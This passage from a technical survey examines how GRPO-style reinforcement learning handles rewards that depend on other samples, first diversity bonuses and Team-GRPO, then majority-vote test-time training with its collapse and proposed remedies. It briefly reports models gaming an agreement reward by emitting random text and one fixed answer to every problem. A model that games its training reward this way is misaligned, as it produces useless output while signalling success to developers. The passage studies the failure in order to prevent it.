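The first is the expected reward of $y$ itself. The second, the externality of $y$, is the expected total reward of the other samples in its group. For an ordinary reward, the externality is the same for every $y$.

Let $J$ be the expected average reward of a group. Because the trainer draws the responses independently, the usual policy-gradient formula applies to the group as a whole, with the total reward multiplying each response's direction:

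$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac1G\sum_k \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_j r_j\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{own}(y)+\text{ext}(y))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The second step holds because all positions in the group are interchangeable, and the expected total reward of a group containing $y$ is $\text{own}(y)+\text{ext}(y)$.

REINFORCE, with a baseline that does not depend on the group, multiplies each direction by the response's own reward alone, so the externality drops out. GRPO subtracts the group average, which is the same as subtracting the average of the other responses, apart from a constant factor. Given $y$, that average is $\text{ext}(y)/(G-1)$ in expectation. All three updates therefore point in the direction

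$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{own}(y)+w\,\text{ext}(y))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big],$$

where the weight $w$ is +1 for the true gradient, 0 for REINFORCE and $-1/(G-1)$ for GRPO.

Anschel and colleagues argue that GAPO's updates are unbiased because the reward formula does not contain the policy's parameters. That condition is enough for the formula for $\nabla_\theta J$ to hold, but that formula multiplies each response's direction by the group's total reward, whereas GRPO multiplies it by the response's own reward minus the average.

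The own value is the reward $R(y;\pi_\theta)$ from the first section, where the target is the other samples that the policy typically produces in a group. Training with weight 0 treats this target as fixed and so searches for a performatively stable policy, while weight +1 searches for a performatively optimal one. GRPO's negative weight leads to neither in general, though the resulting policy approaches the stable one as group size increases.

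### A tournament within the group

GRPO scores each response by its reward minus the average reward of its group. These differences sum to zero, so Gao and colleagues describe training as a tournament, in which a response can gain either by receiving a higher reward or by lowering the rewards of the others. They compare this to natural selection in small populations, which can favor harming rivals.

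Consider a bonus for the average distance between a response and its groupmates. An unusual response raises its own bonus, and it raises its groupmates' bonuses by the same amount in total. The true gradient counts this contribution twice, REINFORCE counts it once, and GRPO counts it $1-1/(G-1)$ times. Relative to the true gradient, GRPO keeps a fraction

$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$$

of the bonus. This is 0 for pairs, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight, and it never reaches one half.

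In pairs, GRPO gives no credit at all for variety. Suppose two responses both have a quality of 0.8, and the reward is the quality multiplied by $1+2d$, where $d$ is the distance between them. Two completely different responses each earn 2.4, and two identical ones each earn 0.8. In both cases the rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero. If the qualities differ, the first response's advantage is

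$$\tfrac12(q_1-q_2)(1+2d).$$

The distance between two responses only strengthens the preference for the better one, and this effect is largest when the responses differ most. Raising the weight on diversity can therefore make diversity fall faster.

### Matching a 60/40 split

Suppose 60% of a population would answer yes to a survey question and 40% no, and the developer wants the model to answer in the same proportions. One reward that Gao and colleagues study is twice the answer's target share minus the share of the other samples in its group that gave the same answer. The average reward is highest when the model's answer probabilities match the target shares exactly.

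If the model says yes with probability $p$, a yes has an expected reward of $1.2-p$ and a no has an expected reward of $0.8-(1-p)$. At the target split of 60/40, these are 0.6 and 0.4, so training that treats the other samples as fixed makes yes more common until the split reaches 70/30, where both expected rewards are 0.5.

But each additional yes also lowers the rewards of the other yes answers in its group. Counting this effect in full doubles the penalty for repetition and moves the balance back to 60/40. GRPO counts it with the opposite sign, which favors the common answer even more. With weight $w$, the two answers balance when

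$$1.2-(1+w)\,p = 0.8-(1+w)(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac12+\frac{0.2}{1+w}.$$

| Method | Weight on the externality | Final split | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 1 | 60/40 | 0.52 |
| REINFORCE | 0 | 70/30 | 0.50 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | −1/7 | 73/27 | 0.48 |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | −1/3 | 80/20 | 0.44 |
| GRPO, pairs | −1 | 100/0 | 0.20 |

The formula has no solution for pairs. Two matching answers get equal rewards and produce no update. When the answers differ, yes gets 1.2 and no gets 0.8, so every update favors yes, however rare no has become.

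An equal target avoids the problem. With a 50/50 target, the answers balance at 50/50 for any group of three or more, and GRPO only weakens the push towards that balance. GAPO aims for equal shares and uses groups of 32, which may be why it works well despite the bias. On ten unseen lists of eight items, its models' picks differed from an equal split by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of less than 0.1, compared with more than 0.3 for every other model. When asked 500 times for an item such as a city or a food, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model named 147 different ones on average, up from 24 before training.

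### Rewards with no underlying objective

The amount that response $y$ earns from being grouped with $y'$ can be split into a symmetric part, which both responses receive equally, and an antisymmetric part, which one gains and the other loses. For a reward of quality times distance, these are

$$S=\frac{q+q'}{2}\,d, \qquad A=\frac{q-q'}{2}\,d.$$

If two responses have qualities of 0.9 and 0.5 and the distance between them is 1, each receives a reward of 0.7. Transferring 0.2 from the worse response to the better one brings the rewards to 0.9 and 0.5.

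The antisymmetric part of the reward transfers reward between samples without changing the group's total, so it contributes nothing to the true gradient. GRPO multiplies this part by $G/(G-1)$ and the symmetric part by $(G-2)/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the group size. In groups of two, the symmetric part is multiplied by zero, leaving only the transfers.

If an update follows the gradient of some function of the policy, a small increase in the probability of $y'$ must change the push towards $y$ by as much as an equal increase in the probability of $y$ changes the push towards $y'$. For the transfers, these two changes are $A(y,y')$ and $A(y',y)$, which have opposite signs, so in general GRPO does not follow the gradient of any function. An exception is a transfer equal to the difference between two fixed scores, which acts like an ordinary reward. Without such a function, the argument that small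 steps cannot cycle, which holds for GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, does not apply. Some rewards of this kind do produce cycles, such as win rates when no answer beats all the others.

### Crediting each response with what it adds

Gao and colleagues correct the weight with a method called Team-GRPO. Each response's advantage is $G$ times the change it makes to the average reward:

$$A_k = G\,\big(\bar r(\text{group}) - \bar r(\text{group without } y_k)\big).$$

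The first term gives the total reward of the group, which multiplies the direction in the true gradient. The second term does not depend on $y_k$, so it is a valid baseline.

In the example of the four jokes, suppose all have a quality of 1. Their rewards are 2/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, with an average of 5/6, so GRPO gives each repeated joke an advantage of −1/6 and each of the others +1/6. If one of the repeated jokes is removed, the remaining three are all different and their average reward is 1, so the removed joke's Team-GRPO advantage is $4(5/6-1) = -2/3$. If one of the other jokes is removed instead, the average falls to 2/3, so that joke's advantage is +2/3. Team-GRPO responds four times as strongly as GRPO to repetition, but only 4/3 times as strongly to differences in quality. Its relative weight on variety is therefore three times as large, as the fraction of 1/3 for groups of four implies.

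In *SetPO*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had earlier added the same kind of credit for diversity to GRPO's usual advantages. They show that a response's contribution to diversity is its own novelty minus a penalty for making similar responses less novel. Their method raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on six maths benchmarks from 47.2% with GRPO to 52.8%.

The problem is most obvious when the trainer gives the whole group one score, because subtracting the average then leaves every advantage at zero. *Sample What You Say* split 256 responses into four subgroups and compared the subgroups' scores, but this did not reduce the error. In *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the trainer also compares the diversity of whole groups. The comparison itself is sound, because the responses in one group do not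 affect the diversity of another.

For rewards based on pairwise distances, Team-GRPO reuses distances the trainer has already calculated. A reward from a judge that reads the whole group needs $G$ additional judgments. When a group has only two responses, removing one leaves no pair to measure a distance between, so Gao and colleagues estimate the baseline from the remaining response and the rest of the batch.

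If the pairwise bonus is purely symmetric, multiplying its coefficient by $2(G-1)/(G-2)$ makes GRPO's expected update point in the same direction as the true gradient. The multiplier is 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight. In the survey example, tripling the penalty for repetition in groups of four gives 60/40. No multiplier works for groups of two, or for larger groups if the reward also contains transfers that do not simply follow the symmetric part. With graded quality scores multiplied by embedding distances (distances between numerical representations of meaning), the best coefficient found in a search achieved 11%, 89% and 96% of Team-GRPO's objective for groups of two, four and eight.

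*Sample What You Say* doubles the penalty for repetition, which is the right correction for REINFORCE. But it then subtracts the group average, which leaves a bias of order $1/G$ towards fewer answers. For a 60/40 target, the result would be 65/35 in groups of four but 60.2/39.8 in the groups of 64 that the paper uses.

The correction makes updates noisier. In an exact calculation with a diversity bonus, after rescaling both methods to the same step size, Team-GRPO's variance was 5.3 times GRPO's for groups of 3, and 1.1 to 2.1 times for groups of 4, 8 and 16. Using more prompts per step reduces this noise but not GRPO's bias, which amounted to 39% to 86% of the true gradient.

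### Tests on a 9-billion-parameter model

Gao and colleagues first tested the predicted fixed points on a task where they could read the policy directly. Qwen3.5-9B answered four-option prompts with a single letter, so the probabilities of the four letters were the whole policy. Each response earned the quality of its chosen option (1, 0.5, 0.2 or 0) plus a bonus equal to the share of other responses in its group that chose a different option. The table shows the percentage of answers for each option after 500 steps.

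| Method | Group size | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 |
| GRPO | 4 | 87.5, 12.5, 0, 0 | 87.8, 12.2, 0, 0 |
| REINFORCE | 4 | 75, 25, 0, 0 | 75.0, 24.8, 0.2, 0 |
| Team-GRPO | 4 | 53.7, 28.7, 13.8, 3.7 | 53.2, 28.8, 13.6, 4.5 |
| GRPO, bonus tripled | 4 | 53.7, 28.7, 13.8, 3.7 | 53.8, 28.6, 13.0, 4.6 |

In all 12 runs with an exact prediction, the predicted and observed results differed by a total of less than 2 percentage points across the four possible answers. This is unusually close for a theory of language-model training, but the task had only four answers and the runs used no KL penalty.

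The second test used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. The model was trained on 32,372 combinations of question and country to answer as a randomly chosen adult from the given country, with the reward from the 60/40 example. The test measured the squared error between the model's answer shares and the real ones on 510 new questions.

| Method | Pairs | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
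|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| REINFORCE | 0.13 | same expected update | same expected update |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The untrained model's error was 0.20, so training in pairs with GRPO more than doubled it. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of that model's samples gave the same answer. With larger groups, GRPO did slightly better than no training but still had more than twice Team-GRPO's error. Across 13 configurations, the predicted and measured shares of the most common answer had a correlation of 0.995, though the measured shares were on average 0.05 lower. Team-GRPO's remaining error is consistent with its fixed point, since the model had to predict opinions on questions that were not in its training data.

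The third test used NoveltyBench, a benchmark in which the model answers each open-ended prompt ten times. The reward for an answer was its quality multiplied by (1 + 2d), where d is its average distance from the other answers in its group. The benchmark's utility score adds up the quality of the answers that differ from earlier ones, giving later answers less weight.

| Model | Distinct answers | Utility | Quality of the first answer |
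|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, pairs | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, pairs | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the model trained with GRPO in pairs answered 23 in seven of ten attempts, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes. As predicted, raising the diversity weight from 0.25 to 2 made responses more alike under GRPO in pairs, and the average distance between them during training fell from 0.193 to 0.147. GRPO's first answers still scored higher at both group sizes, so a developer who needs only one good answer would prefer it.

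### How much variety GRPO loses in practice

Most of the published methods use groups larger than two, so the collapse in pairs does not describe them. DARLING uses groups of 8, GAPO 32 and *Sample What You Say* 64. In exact calculations for a reward like DARLING's, GRPO reaches 83% of Team-GRPO's objective in pairs and 96% in groups of 8. GRPO does worse with other rewards. When the reward is correctness times the number of different strategies in the group, its share falls from 67% in pairs to 44% in groups of 8, because the policy settles on one correct strategy.

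DARLING's original results fit the milder prediction. Li and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter model gave 5.49 distinct answers on NoveltyBench after training with DARLING, slightly more than the 5.28 before training. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, rose from 31.9% to 55.2%. Gao and colleagues saw a loss of variety with groups of the same size, but under their reward, a response that duplicated others in its group kept its full quality score. Such a response gets no reward under DARLING, so the pressure for variety may be strong enough to work despite the lost weight.

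In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) reported a separate comparison that was less favorable to DARLING. They trained Qwen3-8B with groups of eight and generated 64 responses per prompt. DARLING raised quality from 90.5 to 93.6 out of 100, but the average distance between responses fell from 12.3 to 11.7 on a 100-point scale. A reward of quality times embedding distance raised the distance to 26.0 but lowered quality to 87.5.

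Larger groups did not remove this trade-off. Using an added reward for differing from the untrained model's responses, Albalak and colleagues increased the group size from 8 to 64. The average distance between responses fell steadily, and quality and the number of distinct answers were lowest at 64. Albalak and colleagues argue that reinforcing any particular creative response makes it more common and so less novel. The externality does not explain the decline, since GRPO keeps slightly more of a pairwise bonus as groups grow (3/7 at a group size of 8 and 31/63 at 64).

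Their alternative trains a second model to write a short hint for each prompt, while the model that answers stays unchanged. Part of the hint's reward is the variety among eight responses written with it. That variety does not depend on the other hints in the group, so for this part of the reward the baseline argument holds and GRPO keeps the full weight. The method produced an average of 16.1 distinct responses per prompt that were both good and unlike the untrained model's, compared with 6.0 for quality times distance and 1.8 for DARLING. Training takes more compute because the method generates eight responses to score each hint.

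### Variety among correct answers

Variety can also disappear when the reward says nothing about it. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, model training as a smooth flow in which the log-probability of each response grows at a rate equal to its score minus the average score. For two correct responses $a$ and $b$, this gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b}=F_a-F_b,$$

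where $F$ is the score that the training method assigns.

They compare STaR, direct preference optimization and GRPO. STaR fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions. In their model, a solution's score is its share of the correct samples, so the most common solution becomes more common until it dominates. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, favors the rarer correct solutions and makes the proportions more equal. GRPO gives all correct responses the same score, as *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) also observes, so their proportions stay the same on average. But nothing corrects random changes from sampling, so the proportions drift until few solutions are left.

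Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar simulated this with 12 possible responses, eight of them correct and divided among three strategies. STaR collapsed almost at once. With batches of 16, GRPO typically settled on a single response after about 4,700 steps, but with batches of 64 it had not settled after 5,000.

The neutral drift depends on their choice of a natural gradient. If the trainer instead applies the ordinary gradient to a separate log-odds parameter for each response, two equally rewarded responses follow

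$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b}=(p_a-p_b)(F-\bar F),$$

where $F$ is their common score and $\bar F$ is the average. As long as some responses are still wrong, $F$ is above the average and the more common correct response extends its lead. This agrees with the finding of Rad and colleagues that the initially most common kind of correct solution displaces the others. Under either gradient, GRPO does nothing to protect the rarer solutions.

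To preserve variety, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar add an entropy bonus and a penalty on the average similarity of two randomly drawn correct responses. They prove that the flow then converges to a single mixture in which every response keeps some probability. Their update counts the similarity penalty twice, as the true gradient does. Putting the same penalty into each response's reward and training with GRPO would apply only $(G-2)/(G-1)$ times the penalty, where $G$ is the number of responses sampled per prompt, and would apply none when $G=2$.

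The entropy bonus also protects wrong answers. If a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the final ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{p_{\text{wrong}}}{p_{\text{right}}}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1-2\beta s}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the weight on entropy, $\beta$ is the weight on similarity, and $s$ is the correct response's average similarity to the policy's correct responses, counting wrong ones as zero. With three equally common strategies, $s$ is about 1/3. If $\beta = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, each wrong response is about 17 million times less likely than a right one. If $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it is only about 65 times less likely. That would matter little with the four wrong responses in the simulation, but a language model can write vastly more wrong solutions than right ones, and together they could outweigh the correct ones.

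## The majority answer as the answer key

Majority-vote rewards score a response higher when it agrees with the model's other samples, unlike diversity rewards, which score it higher when it differs from them. Developers use majority-vote rewards on problems that have no answer key, and treat the model's most common answer to each problem as the label.

### Training on votes

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the same problems it has to solve. For each problem, the trainer samples 64 responses and treats the most common final answer as correct. It then takes 32 of the responses, gives each a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 otherwise, and updates the policy with GRPO.

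A 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Its learning curve on MATH-500 stayed close to that of a model trained on the true answers to those problems. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Part of the gain probably had little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 32.5% of the second-hardest group, and it wrote longer responses to the easiest problems than to the harder ones. Training raised its accuracy on the easiest problems to 71.2% and cut its average response to them from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses could not exceed 3,072 tokens, so the model may have learned mainly to stop and state an answer it could already find.

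### Why wrong labels can do limited harm

A majority vote is often more accurate than a single response. If the model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the majority answer among 15 responses is right 79% of the time. Training on the majority answer makes individual responses match it more often, so accuracy rises on such problems.

Even a wrong label produces some correct rewards. A wrong answer that differs from the wrong label gets 0, the same reward it would get under the correct label. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, the labels were right for only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards were right. The model's wrong answers were scattered, and the most common answer made up only 16.6% of its outputs.

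Reward accuracy makes the signal look better than it is, though. When the majority answer is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong response. *TRUER* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) gives an example with 32 responses, of which 18 share a wrong answer, 10 are right and 4 give other wrong answers. Only those last 4 get the correct reward, so reward accuracy is 12.5%. If instead 5 responses share a wrong answer, 2 are right and 25 give scattered wrong answers, reward accuracy rises to 78%. But the update still favors a wrong answer, and the right answer gets the same negative advantage as the scattered ones. Because GRPO's update is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards, its push towards the shared wrong answer is 73% as strong as in the first case.

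The model therefore has to improve on problems with a wrong majority mostly by training on other problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) explains that this can happen because wrong votes on different problems push the shared parameters in inconsistent directions, so their effects partly cancel across a batch. For the first 15 steps, training accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of a run with true labels. The base model had a wrong majority on 66 of 134 hard test problems, almost none of which were in the training data. After 20 steps, 13 of the 66 had a correct majority, about three times as many as resampling alone would explain.

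This transfer also lets a model outperform its original votes. In one of Zuo and colleagues' runs, the trained model's average accuracy on single responses was more than 20 points higher than the untrained model's accuracy when voting over 16 responses.

### A model with two possible answers

Suppose that on a single problem the policy gives the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The trainer takes $N$ votes, where $N$ is odd, and the majority answer is right with probability $P$. Assume for now that the votes come from separate samples, not the responses being scored. A right response then earns $P$ on average, and a wrong one earns $1-P$.

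Let the policy's only parameter be the log-odds of the right answer, $z = \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. Increasing $z$ raises the log-probability of the right answer at rate $1-p$ and lowers that of the wrong answer at rate $p$. The expected policy-gradient update is therefore

$$p\,P\,(1-p) - (1-p)(1-P)\,p = p(1-p)(2P-1).$$

With a natural gradient, $p$ changes at a rate proportional to this expression. An ordinary gradient multiplies that rate by another factor of $p(1-p)$, which affects the speed but not the direction.

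For three votes, $P = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$. If $p = 0.4$, then

$$P = 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352,$$

so the update is $0.24 \times (-0.296) = -0.071$ and the right answer loses ground. That makes the next vote less reliable. By the time $p$ has fallen to 0.3, the vote is right only 21.6% of the time.

The update is zero when $p$ is 0, one half or 1. If $p$ is slightly above one half, it rises because the vote is usually right, and if it is slightly below, it falls. One half is therefore an unstable fixed point, and 0 and 1 are stable. The average agreement reward is lowest at one half and reaches its maximum of 1 at both 0 and 1, so always giving the wrong answer ($p = 0$) is performatively optimal as well as stable. The reward lacks the kind of stable signal that anchored retraining in the section on performative prediction.

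In practice, the scored responses usually take part in the vote. With three responses and no division by the standard deviation, including them in the vote shrinks GRPO's expected update at $p = 0.4$ from −0.071 to −0.032. The boundary stays at one half because the reward treats the two answers alike, so swapping them reverses the update's sign.

### What more votes change

The table gives the probability that the vote is right for three starting policies.

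| Votes | Right 40% of the time | Right 48% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 47% | 65% |
| 15 | 21% | 44% | 79% |
| 65 | 5% | 37% | 95% |

Sampling more votes identifies the policy's most common answer more reliably, which helps if that answer is right and does harm if it is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate these two sources of error in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. The chance that the sampled majority differs from the policy's true majority falls exponentially with the number of votes, but the share of problems on which the true majority is wrong stays the same.

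Near the boundary, sampling noise can carry a problem from one side to the other. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often this happens when each answer has its own parameter and the steps are small. If an answer starts behind the leader by $\zeta$ in log-odds, it eventually wins with probability

$$\Pr\!\left(Y > \frac{\zeta}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right),$$

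where $Y$ is a standard normal variable, $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar\sigma$ measures the noise in the votes relative to the feedback.

For two answers, their formula gives $\bar\sigma = 2/3$ with groups of three and about 0.28 with groups of 65. If the right answer starts at 48% (a log-odds deficit of 0.08) and the step size is 0.02, it wins about 20% of the time with groups of three and about 2% with groups of 65. Smaller steps have a similar effect to larger groups, since both average out the noise before the feedback dominates.

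One answer usually becomes the settled winner early in training. Hwang and colleagues trained three language models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner on any of 1,792 decided questions. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern on maths problems, where correct minority answers could still recover during the first third of training on MATH-500 and for a shorter time on AIME.

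With more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority, even from 30%, if every wrong answer is less common. But in a real network the answers share parameters, so training on the less common answers can lower the probability of one of the two leading answers more than the other. An answer that starts slightly behind may therefore be more likely to win. When Hwang and colleagues left this effect out, they had to assume a step size 12 to 40 times too large to match the results.

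### One answer for every problem

If training on one problem did not affect the others, the model would settle on its initial majority answer for most problems, and accuracy would level off near that of the initial vote. Because all problems share the model's parameters, training can raise accuracy above this level at first, but it can also push accuracy far below it later.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with majority-vote rewards on three problem sets and tested it on other competitions. Peak accuracy was about double the untrained model's for each training set. For two of the sets, it matched the peak reached by training with true answers. On the third, a harder collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the level reached with true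 answers, then fell sharply. Accuracy collapsed in a similar way when the model was trained for more than two passes through one of the easier sets.

The reward jumped as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This answer earns the full reward on each problem because all the responses agree. A fixed answer is also easier to learn than mathematics, so training long enough on agreement alone can lead a model to one.

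Two theoretical papers trace this collapse to shared parameters. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that combining answer-level feedback with parameter sharing inevitably leads to one answer for all inputs. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) simulates two-answer problems coupled through a shared parameter. The runs could collapse to the same answer for most problems even though 80% of the initial majorities were correct and neither answer was more common overall. High initial label accuracy therefore does not guarantee a good result.

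Collapse can also be harder to reverse than to prevent. Hwang and Hwang varied the strength of exploration while training on 64 multiple-choice questions with the majority reward. In one pair of runs, the policy collapsed when they lowered that strength to 0.53, but a collapsed policy did not recover until they raised it to 0.74. In a collapsed run, the same letter was the most likely answer to every question, and accuracy was 12%, close to chance for questions with ten options.

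Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that on a small set the model soon gives a consistent answer to each problem. Every group then has identical rewards, so the updates stop, and there are no new problems to push the model towards a universal answer.

But a small set does not ensure stability. Wang and colleagues report a run on AIME 2025, also with 30 problems, in which agreement approached 100% while accuracy fell to zero, though it had started at only 0.8%. Results for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,351 maths questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, are stronger evidence. Plain majority voting lowered its accuracy there from 39.5% to 10.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family improved from 72.4% to 76.1% on these questions, as expected under the two-answer model.

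The agreement reward rises in both outcomes, so it cannot distinguish them. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) treats a widening gap between the agreement reward and the true reward as the sign that a collapse is under way. Measuring that gap requires knowing the correct answers to some of the problems.

### Slower and better votes

Many proposed remedies change how the model votes without adding outside information. M-GRPO (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2025), for example, adds lag by taking a quarter of the votes from a second model whose parameters are a running average of the policy's.

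Bai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems without giving it the answers. With plain majority voting, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 61.5% to 79.2%, then fell to 47.5% by the end of training. Sampling more responses per problem delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. With M-GRPO, final accuracy was 79.7%.

The two-answer model suggests that the lag does not remove the fixed point at the wrong answer, because nothing changes if the policy and the averaged model both always give that answer. On a problem with a wrong majority, the averaged model votes for the wrong answer too. But lag can resist a sudden shift to a template answer. Suppose the current policy casts 24 votes and the averaged model casts 8, with all 8 going to the old answer. If the policy's votes are split between the template and the old answer, the template needs more than two thirds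 of them to win, instead of just over half without the averaged model.

That protection lasts only until the averaged model catches up with the policy. With the coefficient of 0.99 that Bai and colleagues give as an example, the averaged model closes half the gap to a fixed policy in 69 updates. As in the two-timescale analysis, slowing the target can delay a runaway without removing its cause. M-GRPO outlasted plain voting, but it could still collapse in a longer run.

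*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes RLER, a method that weakens the link between a policy and its labels by having two policies vote together, each contributing 8 of the 16 responses. RLER also gives partial credit to minority answers when the vote is uncertain, and trains on fewer of the responses it rates as unreliable.

The partial credit is based on an experiment in which Tan and colleagues corrupted the rewards for arithmetic problems in controlled ways. At the same overall error rate, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. A wrong majority answer causes both errors, and the damage grows as more responses agree with it.

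A 7-billion-parameter model that initially averaged 25.7% on six maths benchmarks reached 33.0% after training with plain voting, 37.5% with RLER and 38.9% with true answers. RLER also preserved more variety than plain voting. The chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts was 54.8% before training, and fell to 52.8% with RLER and 47.1% with plain voting. These are substantial improvements, but nothing outside the two policies checks their answers, so if both favor the same wrong answer, their joint vote will too.

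CoRE (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) replaces the vote count with a measure of how well the responses support each other. Responses support each other only if they give the same answer, and the support is stronger if their reasoning uses similar wording and the model assigned their text a high probability. The label is the answer of the group with the strongest support.

A right minority can therefore beat a wrong majority, though the bar is high. If $n$ right responses compete with $m$ wrong ones, the support between two right responses has to exceed the support between two wrong ones by a factor of

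$$\frac{m-1}{n-1}.$$

For 8 right and 24 wrong responses, the factor is 23/7, or about 3.3. Similar wording alone is unlikely to make up that difference. Higher confidence in the right responses can make it up, but if the model is more confident when it is wrong, the same weighting puts the right answer further behind.

Mehrish and Vascon compared CoRE with plain voting in 42 combinations of model and benchmark, with three runs each. On average, CoRE raised accuracy by 21.7 percentage points and plain voting raised it by 20.4. CoRE's largest advantage was 7.5 points. It also needed 54% to 70% fewer steps to reach the accuracy at which plain voting levelled off. But the average difference of 1.3 points is small compared with the gain from voting itself, and all the information CoRE uses comes from the current policy. CoRE can start more problems on the right side of the boundary, but it adds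 nothing that would help a collapsed policy recover.

Other methods try to block collapse or detect it early. *Don't Peek at the Answer* stops the trainer from updating the policy directly on the final-answer part of a response, so learning has to go through the reasoning. This keeps the model from learning a template answer directly, but the label still comes from the majority. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window* tracks how often each problem's majority answer changes. Frequent changes mean the model has not settled on an answer. A drop in the rate means it has formed a consensus, which may be right or wrong.

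### Adding an anchor

The simplest way to keep the target stable is to fix the votes before training. Shafayat and colleagues had the untrained model vote once on every problem, then trained it against the stored majority answers. Training remained stable, and accuracy was comparable to training with updated labels. With fixed labels, the model can no longer earn a reward on every problem by repeating one template answer, because the answer has to match each problem's stored label.

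Unlike M-GRPO's slowly changing votes, fixed votes cannot follow the policy into a collapse. But a wrong stored label keeps training the model towards the wrong answer, because better votes later in training cannot replace it. The comparable accuracy in this experiment suggests that not updating the labels did little harm.

A KL penalty towards the original model is another anchor, and most of these methods already include one. *SIMIT* (2026) calculates its effect when the trainer fully optimizes the policy in every round and the vote always picks the initial majority answer. If that answer is wrong and has initial probability $p_0(m)$, the probability of the right answer goes from $p_0$ to

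$$\frac{p_0}{1 + p_0(m)\,\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)},$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Without division by the standard deviation, further rounds change nothing. With $p_0 = 0.4$, $p_0(m) = 0.6$ and $\beta = 1$, the right answer falls to 0.20 and stays there.

A strong enough penalty thus limits the loss and prevents collapse. Shafayat and colleagues used a weight of 0.001, and Bai and colleagues used 0.005. Both weights are so small that the formula leaves the right answer with almost no probability, which is consistent with the collapse in their runs.

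Checking answers with a tool can change which side of the boundary a problem starts on. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) use a separate language model to turn each response's reasoning into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the response's answer, that response gets extra votes.

Suppose a response that passes the check counts as three votes, and that 60% of right responses and 20% of wrong ones pass. Right responses then carry 2.2 votes on average and wrong ones carry 1.4. With many responses, the right answer wins the vote if

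$$2.2\,p > 1.4\,(1-p), \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > 0.39.$$

The problem with $p = 0.4$ would now improve, whereas plain voting would make it worse. If right and wrong responses passed equally often, the boundary would stay at one half no matter how many extra votes a pass added.

In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 20.8% with tool checks and 15.8% with plain voting. The gain on MATH-500 was smaller, from 73.0% to 74.6%. It was about 2 points on each of the three harder levels, where wrong majorities are more common, and only 0.2 points on each of the two easiest. Tool checks only partly anchor the reward, because the program follows the response's own reasoning. If a response misreads the problem, the code can correctly compute the wrong answer, which then gets extra votes.

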